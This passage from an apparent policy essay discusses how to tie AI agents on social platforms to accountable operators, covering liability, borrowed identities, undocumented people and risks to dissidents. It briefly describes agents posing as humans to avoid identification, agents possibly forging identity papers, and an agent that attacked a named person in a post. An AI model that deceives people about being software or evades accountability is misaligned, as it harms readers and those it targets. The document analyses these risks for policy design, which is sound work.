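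Most hobbyists will not register their agents unless a platform requires it, and a platform that does may lose users to one that doesn't. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts could consider precautions such as registration when deciding a launcher's liability. A volunteer who registered the agent, limited its powers and kept proper logs would then have some protection if the agent still made a mistake.

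If a client hires a firm to run a campaign, tracing the agent's activity would probably identify only the firm. LKM, the French agency, could register as the owner of its 70 news sites without naming the customer who wanted favourable articles about Congo. A platform could require the client's credential as well as the firm's for paid political work. But a firm that sells secrecy would have good reason to leave out the client's credential, and the platform would need payment records to prove that a client existed.

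Including the client could also protect an honest donor. Under a principle called scope attenuation, each person or agent in a chain can pass on only the powers they hold. If the donor authorised posts about transport from one named account, the consultant could not use that authority to create a dozen accounts posing as neighbours. If the consultant created them anyway, the record would show that the consultant had gone beyond the donor's instructions. For this to work, services need a common way to describe and compare permissions, which does not yet exist.

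A state intelligence service can defeat the identity check by issuing genuine passports for people who do not exist. Platforms could respond by recording which issuer vouched for each account. If one government office had verified 300 new accounts that all attacked candidate B, the platform could investigate them together or stop accepting that office's credentials. But rejecting every credential from a hostile state would also exclude its honest citizens, including the government's opponents. Even if the system revealed a real officer's name, a foreign court might be unable to act against the officer.

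Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids the model provider but still needs a platform to post on. The platform can ask for a credential regardless of which model wrote the text, so it can still tie the agent's activity to that person even when the model won't refuse the instruction.

The instructions and drafts would still be on the launcher's computer, out of reach. Cloud companies could ask customers who run large numbers of agents for proof that they use identifiers and logs, as Chan and colleagues propose, but this would not cover someone running a small model on a laptop.

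### Borrowed identities and agents that pose as people

Someone running a covert campaign can steal or forge identity documents, or pay people to lend their names. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents themselves might produce fake identity papers or steal real ones. An account verified with someone else's identity may be worse than an unverified one, because readers have more reason to trust it and investigators start with the wrong person.

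The best reply is that borrowing identities on a large scale is expensive and leaves witnesses. BBS, the Istanbul company, controlled about 1,000 accounts on X. If each verified person could have no more than five, BBS would need 200 people to lend their identities. Some would do it for very little money, but each would know something about who paid them, and any of them might talk. Troll farms were easier to investigate for the same reason. This reply applies only to identities that are lent knowingly, since people whose identities were stolen wouldn't know who took them.

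Platforms can make lending a credential riskier by notifying its holder whenever someone uses it to open an account or register an agent. A person whose passport details had been stolen could then revoke the credential immediately, and someone who had lent theirs could no longer say they knew nothing about the agent.

An agent can avoid the system by posing as a person, opening an ordinary account, using a browser as a human would, and presenting no agent ID. As long as this is possible, a missing agent ID is not evidence that a person wrote a post, and a widely used labelling system might even make unlabelled agents more convincing. Tests to distinguish people from software are unreliable and will probably become less reliable as models improve.

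Platforms could reward operators who identify their agents. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe separate "agent channels", which could allow more requests than the pages people use. A volunteer running an open campaign would have a practical reason to use one. A covert operator would have to keep each account slow enough to pass for a person, and so would need more accounts to publish the same amount.

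Another option is to apply the identification requirement to any account that posts above a certain volume, whether a person or an agent runs it. The platform would then not have to prove that software had written anything. A person who posts 500 times a day by hand would also have to identify themselves, but few people post that much.

### People without documents

A check that relies on passports or bank accounts excludes people who have neither, such as some refugees and people whose government refuses to give them papers. These people often have strong reasons to take part in politics. An organisation could vouch for them instead. Chan and colleagues point out that identity binding can involve parties other than the user, such as an overseer or an insurer that accepts some responsibility for the agent. A charity could register a refugee's agent, forward complaints and switch the agent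 off if necessary. The refugee would then depend on the charity's approval, so this should not be their only way to take part.

Expensive requirements also favour large organisations. A company can pay staff to manage credentials, while a volunteer who builds an agent has to do it alone. Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict systems sort agents more by their owners' resources than by their trustworthiness, and that excluded users tend to move to places with no logs. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest a partial answer in Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free, automatic security certificates to websites. A similar service could make agent IDs free, but somebody would still have to pay for the identity checks behind them.

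### Danger to dissidents

A list of who runs which political agent would be very useful to a government that wants to find its critics. Even if no one is arrested, the prospect of exposure can discourage people from reporting wrongdoing or expressing unusual ideas, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper. American courts protect much anonymous political speech, but a company that operates in many countries also receives demands from governments that do not protect such speech.

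The danger is smaller if an intermediary keeps the name sealed and releases it only after a specified procedure, such as a court order supported by evidence. The system can also split the information, so that the issuer knows the volunteer's name but not which agent they run, and a separate registry knows the agent but not the name. A thief or an official would then need both records to link the person to a post. If the two organisations were in different countries, one government could not easily compel both to disclose their records.

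This protection has limits. An intermediary may face threats, change owners or give in to a government on which its business depends. Otsuka and colleagues add that cryptography can hide what a credential contains but not when or to which service an agent presented it. Enough of these details could reveal a dissident's habits. Binding Agent ID carries a further risk because its public, permanent ledger lists all the agents linked to one user's number. If the authorities identified the person behind one agent, they would also know who owned the others.

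The main argument for limiting identity checks to high-volume accounts is that not creating a record is safer than protecting one. In finance, the US regulator of futures markets already collects identifying information only on traders above a certain size, and uses it to combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for social platforms would exempt a dissident whose agent posts five times a day.

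The threshold has to apply to each person rather than each account. If it were 50 posts a day per account, the volunteer's ten accounts could publish 48 each, or 480 in total, without a check. A personhood credential could close this loophole by showing the platform that all ten belonged to the same person, without revealing that person's name. The platform would ask for a full identity only when the combined total passed 50. But even small accounts would then need some proof of personhood, which brings back part of the problem for people without documents.

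A volume threshold would also have missed the case that led Shambaugh to ask for traceable ownership, because MJ Rathbun attacked him in a single post. For agents that publish little, a platform could require a working contact for the launcher, without checking their identity, and suspend the agent if the launcher did not respond to a serious complaint. Shambaugh could then have had the attack taken down within a day or two. He still would not have known whom to sue, but a dissident could run the same kind of agent without having their name on file.
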